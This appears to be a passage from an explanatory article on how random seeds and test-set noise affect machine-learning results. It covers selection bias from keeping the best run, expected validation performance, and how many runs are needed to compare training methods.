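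Recall, the share of correct answer options that a model accepts, also suggests that some runs failed. On MultiRC it averaged 68% with a spread of 38 points, as it would if four runs had a recall of 85% and one rejected every correct option. MultiRC has about 27,000 training examples, so failures are not confined to very small data sets.

The other version of RTE in the study had almost the same number of training examples and used the same five seeds, yet its spread was only 0.47 points. Both recipes ran for ten epochs with batches of ten, but the unstable one used twice the step size. Five seeds per recipe cannot prove that the step size was responsible, but the difference in spread is what one would expect if the failures come from the optimiser and not from a shortage of data.

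None of the five seeds was consistently better than the others across the 13 tasks, not even seed 42, which many programmers use by habit and some consider lucky.

### A 2026 recipe trained three times

Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained three models to reason in Greek; two scored about 76 and the third scored 68.7. The pattern resembles that of the BERT experiments, but the setting is very different. The starting model has 36 billion parameters and uses about 4 billion of them for each token. They trained on about 59,000 worked examples using LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices.

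The low run did not fail outright. Its main fault was leaving out the requested final answer line, which it did on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two runs. It scored 35.6 on logic questions, while the others scored 56.2 and 54.0. When the answer line is missing, the scoring program searches the rest of the text for an answer, so some of the drop may be due to ignoring the format rather than worse reasoning.

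Other properties hardly differed between the three models. All three reasoned in Greek almost every time, so that rate had little room to vary. The typical length of their reasoning could have varied more, but it ranged only from 132 to 152 words.

Before running this check, Kirouane and Petrocheilos had spent weeks interpreting differences between recipes, each trained once. All of those differences were smaller than the 7.7-point gap between the best and worst seeds. For example, they had selected training examples by a measure of how well the reasoning was structured, but later drawing the same number at random changed the score by only 0.5 points.

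One difference between recipes held up across 15 separately trained models, a 6.9-point effect associated with a second phase of training. A permutation test, which shuffles the models' labels to see how often chance gives as large a difference, gave a probability of 0.0008. The effect is smaller than the gap between the three seeds, but it is more credible because it is based on many runs.

### What three runs can establish

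The standard deviation of the three Greek scores is 4.4 points, but three runs measure a standard deviation very poorly. If scores follow a bell curve, and s is the spread measured from n runs of a recipe whose true spread is σ, then (n − 1)s²/σ² follows a known distribution, called chi-squared with n − 1 degrees of freedom. This gives a 95% confidence interval for the true spread as a multiple of the measured one:

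| Runs | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 | 6.28 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.87 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.83 |
| 100 | 0.88 | 1.16 |

Kirouane and Petrocheilos give an interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points for the true spread of the Greek models, and note that they measured the spread for only one recipe and one family of models. Even at the lower end, a difference of two or three points between two single runs would be unremarkable. They estimate that detecting their largest single-run effect, 6.3 points, would have taken about 11 runs of each recipe, which was more than their budget allowed.

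The interval also assumes that scores follow a bell curve, which is doubtful when one of the three lies so far from the others. If the recipe usually works well but occasionally works badly, it is more useful to know how often it works badly. With one bad run in three, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 1% to 91%.

Three good runs are weak evidence that a training recipe is reliable. A recipe that fails one time in ten gives three good runs in a row 73% of the time, and it takes 22 runs to have a 90% chance of seeing at least one failure.

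### Pretraining ten copies of a model

Few groups can afford to repeat pretraining many times. In *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026), one run of a model with 3 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens of text took almost three days on 16 GPUs. That is a small run by current standards.

Much of the public evidence therefore comes from small models. For *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained ten models with different seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seed changed the starting weights and the way the training text was divided into batches. Every run had 143,000 steps.

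Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar across seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues found that only two of the 50 runs were more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Both were 410-million-parameter models whose training loss had suddenly jumped and whose accuracy had dropped. Two cases are too few to show that larger models are less stable in general.

Van der Wal and colleagues also examined statistics of the weights, such as their overall size and how much they varied, in versions of each model saved during training. A statistical model sorted these versions into five states. Stable runs moved through the states in order. The two outliers left one state too early and later fell back to an earlier one, and this began long before their scores dropped. But it came too late to be a practical warning, because reliably predicting a run's final score required at least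 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, whereas the failed BERT runs on CoLA were recognisable within the first epoch.

Models trained with different seeds had similar accuracy but often gave different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Between seeds, κ reached about 0.7 early in training and then settled at about 0.5. If chance agreement on a four-option question is 25%, a κ of 0.5 means that two models choose the same option 62.5% of the time.

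### How far copies converge

Multiple-choice answers show only which option a model prefers. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that copies of the PolyPythias models give to every possible next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical:

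divergence of q from p = Σ p(x) · log(p(x)/q(x))

Suppose one copy gives two possible words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and another gives each 0.5. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0.8 × log(1.6) + 0.2 × log(0.4), or about 0.28 bits.

Using five seeds for each size, Fehlauer and colleagues found four phases:

1. Until about step 16, all copies give nearly equal probability to every token, so they start out alike.
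2. From step 16 to 256, the copies become much more alike. They have learned how common each word is but still mostly ignore the context.
3. From step 256 to 2,000, they move apart quickly as they begin to use context, each in its own way.
4. After step 2,000, they slowly become more alike again.

The models improved steadily throughout, including in the third phase, so copies can get better at predicting text while becoming less similar to one another.

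In the last phase, copies of a model trained from different seeds became similar again, and they did so faster in larger models. Copies of the smallest model never did, and differed about as much at the end of training as at the start. This is some reason to expect larger models to depend less on the seed. The five seeds included one of the two outliers that van der Wal and colleagues had found at 410 million parameters, the largest size, which if anything would exaggerate the differences between runs at that size. All the models are tiny compared with current commercial ones, though, and the trend might not continue. Madaan and colleagues (2024) trained ten copies of a model with 7 billion parameters, but van der Wal and colleagues report that the saved versions are not public.

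The copies agreed most on common words and on function words such as "the" and "of". They agreed least on rare words and on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and for rare words they ended further apart than they started. Scores on a test that depends on rare names or technical terms may therefore vary more between seeds than scores on a grammar test, although Fehlauer and colleagues did not measure this.

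### Pretraining gains that hold in every seed

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested whether a short warm-up on artificial sequences of matching brackets, before pretraining on ordinary text, improves a model. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with and without the warm-up, using three seeds for each, and evaluated it on ten benchmarks. Without the warm-up, the spread between seeds was 0.2 to 1.0 points, depending on the benchmark.

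| Benchmark | Gain, seed 1 | Gain, seed 2 | Gain, seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | +3.6 | +3.4 | +2.7 |
| LAMBADA | +3.1 | +3.3 | +2.8 |
| SciQ | +2.4 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| ARC-Easy | +2.6 | +2.1 | +1.6 |
| PIQA | +2.3 | +1.4 | +1.3 |
| ReCoRD | +1.7 | +1.7 | +0.9 |
| COPA | +0.8 | +1.2 | +2.2 |
| SocialIQA | +0.4 | +1.1 | +1.7 |
| OpenBookQA | +1.9 | +0.2 | 0.0 |
| RACE | −0.6 | −0.4 | +0.6 |

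The gain is positive in all three seeds on eight of the ten benchmarks. If the warm-up made no difference, a given benchmark would show three positive gains only one time in eight. The benchmarks are not independent, because they all test the same models, but the average gain across the ten was also steady across seeds, at 1.8, 1.8 and 1.6 points. The first seed alone would suggest that the warm-up adds 1.9 points on OpenBookQA, but the other two seeds give almost no support for that.

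Each figure is the mean over six versions of the model saved during the second half of training, because scores also vary within a single run. Averaging made a difference on BLiMP, a test of grammar. For one 500-million-parameter model, the warm-up appeared to add 2.9 points at the last step, but it lowered the score by 0.3 points on average over the six saved versions. In half of the 12 comparisons that Yamaguchi and colleagues made on this test, whether the warm-up appeared to help depended on whether they used the last step or the average.

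### Reinforcement learning and other post-training

Reinforcement learning has a source of randomness that ordinary fine-tuning lacks. The model trains on answers it samples itself, so a few lucky answers early on can change what it learns from later. The resulting spread across runs may differ a great deal between recipes.

A related method, self-distillation, has given stable results. In *On-Policy Self-Training*, Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026) had a language model write its own exercises from a list of topics, attempt them, and learn to match the predictions of a second copy that could also see a suggested solution. As in reinforcement learning, the model trained on its own attempts. They repeated the training with three seeds on Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model from Google, and tested it with and without "thinking", in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

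| Benchmark | Gain without thinking | Spread | Gain with thinking | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 10.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| GPQA | 4.0 | 1.0 | 6.5 | 1.0 |
| HellaSwag | 7.5 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | not tested | not tested | 8.2 | 1.2 |
| Average | 7.3 | 0.3 | 4.6 | 0.4 |

Every gain is at least four times the spread. Three runs could severely underestimate any one of these spreads, but they are unlikely to have done so for all of them. A spread of 1.0 on GPQA is only about two questions, since the version used has 198.

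Sick and colleagues also trained the model on its own exercises with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, and with ordinary fine-tuning. Without thinking, the average gain was 1.0 points for GRPO and 1.7 for fine-tuning. With thinking, it was 1.7 and 1.9. The paper reports spreads only for self-training, but if the other two methods vary about as much, the difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of 0.4 to 0.6 points. In that case, the 0.2-point gap would be no evidence that fine-tuning is better, and the 0.7-point gap would be weak evidence.

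Kirouane and Petrocheilos used a different safeguard when they applied reinforcement learning to a fine-tuned Greek model. They trained a control model with random rewards. With real rewards, the share of questions on which the model left out the requested answer line fell from 24% to 2.5%, while the control did not improve. The control is useful because the same share had ranged from 3% to 41% across their three fine-tuning seeds. It shows that further training alone does not fix the fault, but they would have to repeat the reinforcement learning with new seeds to measure how much the result varies.

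### Randomness when a model answers

A language model, unlike an image classifier, can give a different answer each time it receives the same question. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities. One early pick can change the rest of a long solution, so a single trained model can get different scores on repeated runs of the same test.

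If the model's attempts at different questions are independent, the formula for independent errors gives the variance of its score, with eᵢ now standing for the chance that this one model gets question i wrong on a single attempt. AIME, an American mathematics competition that developers often use to test reasoning, has only 30 questions a year. Suppose a model always solves ten of them, never solves another ten, and solves each of the rest half the time. The variance of its score is 10 × 0.25/900, which gives a standard deviation of 5.3 points. Two tests of this model would often differ by seven points or more, with no training in between.

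Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* that scores on mathematical reasoning benchmarks depend heavily on the seed used to generate answers, the sampling settings, the wording of the prompt and even the hardware. When they retested recent models under standard conditions, the gains from reinforcement learning and fine-tuning were often smaller than the models' developers had reported.

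The word "seed" can refer to randomness in training or in testing. In *VANTAGE-Bench*, three seeds meant three tests of one trained model, while in the Greek experiment they meant three trained models. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. That removes the deliberate randomness from the test, so the 7.7-point gap comes from training. Rounding differences can still change which token is picked when two are almost equally probable, but they are unlikely to produce a gap of that size.

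Without greedy decoding, the variance from sampling answers adds to the variance from training. Suppose that separately trained copies differ by a standard deviation of 2 points, and that sampling answers to AIME questions contributes the 5.3 points above. The score from testing one copy once then has a standard deviation of √(2² + 5.3²), or 5.7 points. Averaging ten tests of each copy reduces this to 2.6 points. More tests bring it closer to 2 points but never below, because the remaining variation comes from training and only more training runs can average it out.

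## What happens when the best-scoring run is chosen

People who train a model several times usually keep the run with the highest test score. That run may have produced a better network, or its answers may happen to suit the test examples. How much each contributes to the high score determines whether the extra training was worthwhile and how far to trust the score.

### Reliability

A simple model splits each run's score into three parts:

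test-set accuracy = recipe's average on this test set + genuine deviation + noise

The genuine deviation is the difference between the network's true accuracy and the recipe's average. The noise is the part of the network's score due to chance on these particular test examples. An easy test set raises every run's score equally, so its effect is part of the average and does not change which run scores best.

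If the genuine deviation and the noise are independent, their variances add up to the total variance, which is the square of the spread. Reliability, a term from the theory of psychological tests, is the genuine share of the total:

reliability = genuine variance / total variance

Suppose the genuine deviation has a standard deviation of 1 point and the noise has one of 2 points. The reliability is then 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. If both parts follow bell curves, a run that scores 3 points above average is expected to be only 0.6 points better than the average run. The other 2.4 points are luck and would not carry over to new examples.

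The winner's lead also depends on the number of runs, k. Let m be the expected maximum of k random draws from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives an integral for it:

m = k ∫ x · Φ(x)ᵏ⁻¹ · φ(x) dx

Here φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the chance that a draw falls below x. The integral averages x over the chance that one draw lands at x and the other k − 1 fall below it. A table from the University of Washington gives 1.16 for five draws and 1.54 for ten, and the integral gives 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. The winner's expected lead over the average run is then

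lead in score = m × spread

lead in true accuracy = m × spread × reliability

The table applies these formulas to the best of 20 runs, using spreads that Jordan measured.

| Recipe | Spread (points) | Genuine variation (points) | Reliability | Best of 20 looks better by | Best of 20 is better by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 64 epochs | 0.149 | 0.033 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.014 |
| ImageNet | 0.118 | 0.034 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.018 |
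| BERT-base, fine-tuned | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 1.5 | 0.10 |
| BERT-large, fine-tuned | 2.24 | 2.08 | 0.86 | 4.2 | 3.6 |

On CIFAR-10, the network with the highest test accuracy out of 20 would have a true accuracy about 0.014 percentage points above the average network's, or one more correct image in every 7,000. If 1,000 networks were trained, the top scorer's lead would be 0.48 points on the test set but only 0.024 points in true accuracy. Even a developer who could see each network's true accuracy would gain only 0.06 points by picking the best of 20, because the networks' true accuracies hardly differ.

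With BERT-large, most of the best copy's lead in validation score is real, and Jordan concludes that training the model several times and keeping the best copy makes sense. With BERT-base, the same strategy would mostly pick copies that happen to suit the validation set. When Jordan ranked 1,000 copies of BERT-base by validation score, the top 15% were only 0.09 points better than average on the test set.

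The BERT-large figures are rough because its scores do not follow a bell curve. Some runs fail, and a few very low scores can widen the spread without raising the best score. In the earlier example with one failure in ten runs, the mean is 69.2% and the spread is 5.4 points. The formula would put the best of 20 runs at 79.3%, but no run scores above 71%. When failures cause most of the spread, the benefit of several runs comes from avoiding a failure, and two or three runs provide most of that benefit.

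### The winner's score is too high

Because the winner was partly lucky, its score overstates its true accuracy. Under the same model, the average overstatement is

m × spread × (1 − reliability)

The highest of 20 scores is biased upward by about 0.26 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 points for BERT-large. The bias comes entirely from picking the highest, since each score is right on average before the comparison.

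Dodge and colleagues changed only the random seeds between their runs of BERT-large. On RTE, the best of 625 runs scored 77.3% on the validation set, while two earlier groups had published 70.0% and 70.4% for the same model. On MRPC, the best run scored higher than three newer models, XLNet, RoBERTa and ALBERT.

Luck could account for most of the gain on RTE. If the runs that did not fail averaged 70%, the calibration rule for two categories gives a standard deviation of √(0.30/554), or 2.3 points, with 277 validation examples. The expected maximum of 625 draws is about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean, so the best run would reach about 77% even if all the successful models were equally good. Some of the gain may be real, but we can't tell how much from the winning score.

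A developer can get an estimate of the chosen run's accuracy that is right on average by testing it on examples that played no part in choosing it, because its luck on the validation set does not carry over. The new score is still noisy, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points for a CIFAR-10 network tested on 10,000 new images. If the developer tests several candidates on the new examples and keeps the best, its score is again too high on average, because the new examples have become another validation set.

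Without fresh examples, a developer who knows the reliability can shrink the winner's lead over the average run by multiplying it by the reliability. If CIFAR-10 runs average 94.42%, the winner scores 94.72%, and the reliability is 0.05, the best estimate for the winner is 94.42 + 0.05 × 0.30, or about 94.43%. This corrects for the selection but not for a test set that happens to be easy for every run.

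### Expected validation performance

A best score means little without the number of runs it was chosen from. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) proposed reporting expected validation performance, the best validation score that someone would get, on average, from n training runs. They calculate it for every n up to the number of runs they did, without any further training.

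The calculation uses the fact that the best of n runs is at or below some value only if all n runs are. If a share F of runs score at or below that value, the chance of this is Fⁿ. With B scores sorted from lowest to highest, the share at or below the i-th score xᵢ is i/B, which gives

expected best of n = Σ xᵢ · [(i/B)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/B)ⁿ]

The five scores from the first section are 89.7, 89.9, 90.0, 90.1 and 90.3. For n = 2, their weights are 0.04, 0.12, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.36, so the expected best is 90.11. For n = 1, the weights are equal and the expected best is the mean, 90.0.

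The method applies to any independent random draws, whether of seeds or settings. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 trials with random settings for each of two classifiers that rate film reviews on a five-point scale. Logistic regression, a simple linear method, had the higher expected best score with up to 10 trials, and a convolutional network did better with more than 10. A researcher who ran five trials of each would therefore tend to reach the opposite conclusion from one who ran 50. The expected best score for BiDAF, a model that answers questions about a passage, matched the published score only after 55 trials, which took about 18 days on a graphics processor.

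Few researchers gave enough information for such comparisons. In a sample of fifty papers from a 2018 language-processing conference, only 10% reported the number of trials.

In the 2020 BERT experiments, which applied the method to seeds, the expected best score was still rising at the largest budget, which was 625 runs on three of the four tasks. Evaluating each model ten times per epoch and keeping its best score also raised the expected best score. Each evaluation is another chance of a lucky score, so part of that gain was probably noise.

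Expected validation performance makes unequal budgets visible, but it does not remove the winner's bias. It estimates how high the best validation score will be and does not directly measure the true accuracy of the network with that score. For the CIFAR-10 recipe above, the curve would rise by 0.28 points between one run and 20, while the chosen network's true accuracy improved by 0.014 points.

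### A dispute over the estimate

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the 2019 formula gives values that are too low on average. The formula allows the same run to be drawn more than once from the B scores, so some of its samples contain fewer than n different runs. Tang and colleagues' alternative averages the best score over all sets of n different runs. For the five scores above and n = 2, this gives 90.14 instead of 90.11.

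The gap matters most when n is close to B. In simulations modelled on real searches, with 25 runs per model, the 2019 formula wrongly ranked a simple network above an LSTM, a network that reads text word by word, for budgets of 20 to 25 runs. The bootstrap, a common way to put a confidence interval around the expected best, repeatedly resamples the observed scores. In tests with 50 runs, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only about 70% of the time by n = 20, probably because a resample can never contain a score higher than the best one observed.

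*Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021) responded with simulations. The unbiased formula varied the most from one set of runs to another, and the 2019 formula had the smallest average squared error.

They then compared how often each formula picks the worse of two models. They ran 100 random searches for a convolutional network and 100 for a linear model, which was simpler and performed worse. For each model, they repeatedly drew 15 to 30 of these results and used each formula to estimate the expected best score from that many runs. The unbiased formula wrongly ranked the linear model first more often than the 2019 formula did.

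When n equals the number of runs, the unbiased formula returns the highest score. With 20 runs, the 2019 formula gives that score a weight of about 64% and spreads the rest over the next-best scores. The experiment therefore suggests that comparing two models by their best scores alone is less reliable than also counting the next-best ones. It covers only one pair of models, so the advantage could differ for others.

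### Overfitting the selection score

The same problem arises when developers choose settings, where it can lead to a worse model. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, studied kernel ridge regression, which classifies a new example by its similarity to the training examples. Like neural networks, this method has settings that users choose by a score on limited data. One controls how closely the model fits the training examples, and another how quickly similarity fades with distance.

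In one experiment, researchers generated 1,000 artificial data sets of 64 examples each and adjusted a model's settings step by step to reduce the cross-validation error. Because the data were artificial, they could also measure the true error. The cross-validation error fell throughout, but the true error fell only for the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose, because further adjustments fitted chance features of the 64 examples.

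Tuning more settings gives more opportunities to overfit the selection score. Cawley and Talbot compared the ordinary version of a method, which has one distance setting, with a flexible version that has one for each input. The flexible version can match the ordinary one by making all its distance settings equal, so its best possible result is at least as good. Across 13 standard data sets, however, it was significantly better on only one and significantly worse on most. On a heart-disease data set with 13 inputs, the flexible version had the better selection score but a test error of 22.8%, against 16.7% for the ordinary version.

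Picking a lucky seed of a stable recipe does less harm than picking a lucky setting. The seeds are nearly equal in true accuracy, so the winner is about as good as any other. Settings can differ greatly in true accuracy, so a noisy selection score can result in choosing a worse one. Cawley and Talbot therefore argue that a selection score with low variance can be better than an unbiased one with high variance. A score that is wrong by the same amount for every candidate still ranks them correctly.

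Cawley and Talbot also measured how much selection makes the final result look better than it should. In one common procedure, a researcher chooses the settings once using all the data and then runs cross-validation with those settings fixed, so each test fold has already influenced the settings. On all 13 data sets, this gave a lower error than choosing the settings separately within each fold. The difference averaged about 0.3 points and was 1.2 points on a breast-cancer data set. Such differences were often as large as those between competing methods.

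Another common procedure, which reused settings from the first five random splits of the data, made one classifier look significantly better than two rivals tested more strictly. The difference was not significant when the researchers chose the settings afresh on every split for all three classifiers. They recommend treating the choice of settings as part of training and repeating it for every test. For seeds, this means that if a recipe includes training 20 copies and keeping the best, all 20 runs and the choice between them should be repeated for every test.

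### Searching seeds without meaning to

Picard argues that researchers may accidentally do something similar to publishing the best of 10,000 seeds, which hardly anyone does on purpose. While developing a method, they change settings and parts of the network many times and keep the changes that raise the score. Each change also alters the course of training, so even one with no real effect produces a new random result. Other teams working on similar methods add more of these results, and reviewers then favour the papers with the most impressive numbers. Picard notes that major computer-vision conferences receive more than 10,000 submissions a year, about the same as the number of seeds in the main CIFAR-10 experiment.

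Picard thinks that recent methods do work, but suspects that many results are overstated. Suppose a researcher tries 20 modifications that have no real effect and keeps the highest test score. With the spread of 0.20 points from Picard's longer CIFAR-10 runs, the expected score is about 0.37 points above the recipe's average. On ImageNet, with a spread of 0.10, it is about 0.19 points above. This luck does not add up over successive changes, because each retrained network gets a new random result.

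Luck alone rarely explains a half-point gain on ImageNet. Even if a year's submissions were 10,000 reruns of one recipe, the best would typically score only about 0.39 points above average. On CIFAR-10, the best of only about 100 runs would typically be half a point above average. These estimates assume that the modifications have no effect, and a real improvement of 0.3 points plus a little luck can easily look like half a point.

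In Jordan's split-half test of standard image classifiers, seeds that scored well on one half of the test set scored hardly better than average on the other half. This contradicts Picard's conclusion that some seeds are intrinsically better than others. Picard based that conclusion on the stable spread of scores after convergence, but test-set noise also produces a stable spread.

This makes Picard's worry about published numbers more serious. With a reliability of 0.05, about 95% of the best run's lead exists only on the test set the researchers used, so a paper that reports the best run is reporting a network barely better than the others. Most researchers use the same public test images, so anyone who reruns the published code with the same seed and a deterministic setup will get the same high score, and the luck will look like a reproducible result.

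Jordan's finding also suggests that if researchers make all their choices on a validation set and use the test set once at the end, the final score will mostly be free of the luck that affected those choices. This doesn't prevent reviewers, who see the test scores, from favoring lucky ones. To limit that, Picard recommends that authors vary the seed, and the data split if possible, and report the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum of the scores.

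### Choosing a seed for certified robustness

For certified robustness, meaning provable resistance to small pixel changes, a seed's lead may be largely real. At one size of pixel change, Le and Cao's ten MNIST networks had a spread of 28.9 points, and the best and worst seeds differed by 83 points.

Their comparison of the two halves of the 100 test images also gives an estimate of reliability. If the correlation between halves is r, the reliability of the full test is

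2r/(1 + r)

The reliability is higher than the correlation r because doubling the number of images halves the noise variance. For MNIST, the correlation was 0.986 at that size of pixel change, so the reliability is 0.99 and nearly all of the best seed's lead should hold on new digits.

On the photographs of Mars, how much of the best run's lead was real depended on the size of the change. At the size with the weakest correlation, 0.311, the reliability is 0.47. The spread there was 5.9 points, so the best of ten seeds would look 9 points better than average but actually be about 4 points better. At the largest size, the spread was 11.8 points, and the correlation of 0.733 gives a reliability of 0.85. However, ten networks are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, and the 95% interval around 0.311 runs from about −0.4 to 0.8.

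Le and Cao advise against simply keeping the most robust seed. They say that this treats the seed as a setting to tune after the verification, that a large gain from a new seed gives little confidence that the network has learned the structure of the problem, and that the gain may not carry over to new data. They also discuss the counterargument that a proof concerns one particular network, so a company that deploys only one network may reasonably want the most robust one. Their MNIST results support this argument, provided that the company verifies the chosen network again on fresh images, and the Mars results show why that second check matters.

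The argument against choosing the best-scoring run is stronger when a researcher wants to show that a training method works. Le and Cao examined 11 papers that report improvements in certified robustness without confidence intervals. The largest improvement in each paper ranged from 2.0 to 9.9 points, below the largest spreads on MNIST and Mars. The spread for the Mars networks was significantly larger than an 8.5-point improvement, but not significantly larger than the 9.9-point one.

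The comparison is imperfect because Le and Cao trained small networks with an ordinary classification loss, while several of the 11 papers propose training methods designed to make networks easier to certify. Results from those methods may vary less between seeds. Le and Cao also stopped each MNIST run once its test accuracy reached 99.4%, which partly explains why the accuracies were so similar. Only repeated runs of the methods in the 11 papers could show whether their gains exceed the variation between seeds.

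## Comparing two training methods when every score is noisy

Reporting the best of many runs can make a training method look better than it is. Training one model with each method avoids that bias, but the comparison can still be wrong. Suppose methods A and B each have a standard deviation of 0.2 points across runs, about that of the CIFAR-10 classifiers described earlier, and A is better by 0.2 points on average. The difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of 0.2 × √2, or 0.28 points, so B scores higher 24% of the time. If A is better by 0.5 points on average, B still scores higher 4% of the time.

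Bouthillier and colleagues estimated how often such comparisons go wrong by simulating scores based on the variances they had measured on their five tasks. They counted A as truly better if it would beat B in at least 75% of pairs of runs, and declared A the winner only if it led by about two spreads, the average size of a published improvement. With one run of each method, they declared A the winner in about 10% of cases where the methods were equal (false positives) and missed about 75% of the real improvements (false negatives).

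The figures are similar if scores follow a bell curve. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 1.41 spreads, so if the methods are equal, A leads by at least two spreads about 8% of the time. A method that wins 75% of pairs is better by only 0.95 spreads on average, so it leads by at least two spreads in only about 23% of comparisons. Without a threshold, picking the method with the higher score would favour A half the time when the methods were equal.

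Averaging 50 runs of each method while still requiring a lead of two spreads reduced false positives to below 5% but raised false negatives to about 90%. Averaging removes most of the noise, so a method that is better by one spread almost always shows a lead of about one spread, which is less than the required two. A statistical test such as the t-test avoids this by lowering the required lead as the number of runs grows. With 50 runs of each method, a lead of 0.39 spreads is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

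### Why more runs can stop helping

The best way to measure a method's average performance is to repeat the whole process for each score, with a new data split, a new search for the best settings and new training seeds. Bouthillier and colleagues call this the ideal estimator. If each search tries 200 settings, 100 scores take about 20,000 training runs. Their faster version searches once and reuses the chosen settings for every later run, so 100 scores take about 300 runs. In their experiments, 100 scores took 1,070 hours with the ideal estimator and 21 hours with the faster one.

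The cheap scores are not independent, because they share the same settings. If the single search happened to find unusually good settings, all 100 scores are too high. With V as the variance of one score and ρ as the average correlation between two scores, the average of k scores has this variance:

variance of average = V/k + ρV(k − 1)/k

This formula has the same form as the earlier one for repeated splits, so the variance never falls below ρV. If ρ is 0.5, the average of a thousand correlated runs is only about as precise as the average of two independent ones.

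Varying more sources of randomness lowers ρ. Suppose that the initial weights contribute a variance of 1 to each score, the data split 2 and the search for settings 1, and that these variances simply add up. (In practice they do not quite, as Bouthillier and colleagues note.) A source that stays fixed contributes its whole variance to the average, while a source that changes in every run contributes its variance divided by k. With ten runs:

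| What changes between runs | Spread among the ten scores | Error of their average |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 1.0 | 1.76 |
| Initial weights and data split | 1.7 | 1.14 |
| Everything | 2.0 | 0.63 |

Ten runs that differ only in their initial weights agree more closely than runs that also vary the data split and settings, but their average is a less reliable estimate of the method's performance. All ten share one split and one set of settings, which may favor or hurt the method by chance.

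Bouthillier and colleagues found the same pattern on their tasks. Changing only the initial weights, which they describe as the predominant practice, never gave a more precise average than two ideal runs would. Changing the data split gave an average as precise as that of 2 to 10 ideal runs, depending on the task. Changing everything except the settings matched the precision of 2 to 100 ideal runs without using more compute.

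### Testing how often A wins

Bouthillier and colleagues recommend estimating P(A > B), the probability that a run of A scores higher than a run of B. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train each method k times and match the runs in pairs.
2. Calculate the share of pairs in which A scores higher.
3. Draw k pairs at random from the k observed pairs, allowing repeats, and recalculate the share. Do this many times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.
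4. Conclude that A is better if the lower end of this range is above 0.5 and the upper end is above 0.75.

The first condition in step 4 rules out chance, and the second is meant to rule out improvements too small to matter. If A wins 18 of 29 pairs, the range is roughly 44% to 80%, which includes 50%, so the result is inconclusive. If A wins 21 of 29, the range is about 56% to 89%, and A passes even though it won only 72% of the pairs. The second condition is lenient because it requires only that a true win rate of 75% remain plausible.

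In the simulations, this test had a false positive rate of about 5% and a false negative rate of about 30%, and it worked nearly as well with the low-compute estimator as with the ideal one. The researchers chose the 0.75 threshold because it separated ordinary fluctuations from published improvements on all five tasks, but they say that research communities should set their own thresholds.

The number of pairs needed depends on the threshold, γ. For 5% false positives and 5% false negatives, it is

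pairs ≥ (3.29 / (√6 × (γ − 0.5)))²

This gives 29 for γ = 0.75, 181 for γ = 0.6, and more than 700 for γ = 0.55. Reliably detecting an improvement is therefore impractical for most researchers when the better method wins only slightly more than half the time.

### How many runs a comparison needs

A more common calculation starts from the size of the difference in average scores. If each method has n runs, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of spread × √(2/n). To be significant at the 5% level, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 of these standard deviations from zero. For that to happen 90% of the time, the true difference must be another 1.28 standard deviations further out. Solving for n gives

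runs of each method = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × spread / difference)²

The table gives the results rounded up to whole runs. The last two rows use the spread that Kirouane and Petrocheilos measured for their Greek models and two of the effects they had hoped to test.

| Spread (points) | True difference (points) | Runs of each method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 21 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 84 |
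| 4.4 | 6.3 | 11 |
| 4.4 | 3.2 | 40 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. Accepting a 20% chance of missing a real difference, instead of 10%, reduces the number of runs by about a quarter, because 0.84 replaces 1.28 in the formula. With a spread of 0.2 points, detecting a 0.2-point difference then takes 16 runs of each method instead of 21.

The formula treats the spread as known, so it underestimates the number of runs needed when that number is small. A t-test estimates the spread from the same few runs, so it requires stronger evidence. If the spread is 0.2 points and the true difference is 0.5, a t-test on 4 runs of each method detects the difference about 84% of the time. Reaching 90% takes a fifth run of each method.

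An earlier estimate of the spread may also be wrong. If it comes from three runs, the true spread could plausibly be twice the estimate, and the comparison would then need four times as many runs. The formula assumes that scores follow a bell curve, which they don't when a recipe's runs occasionally fail. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, a tutorial on this kind of calculation for reinforcement learning, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) warn that a test's stated error rates can be inaccurate when its assumptions are violated.

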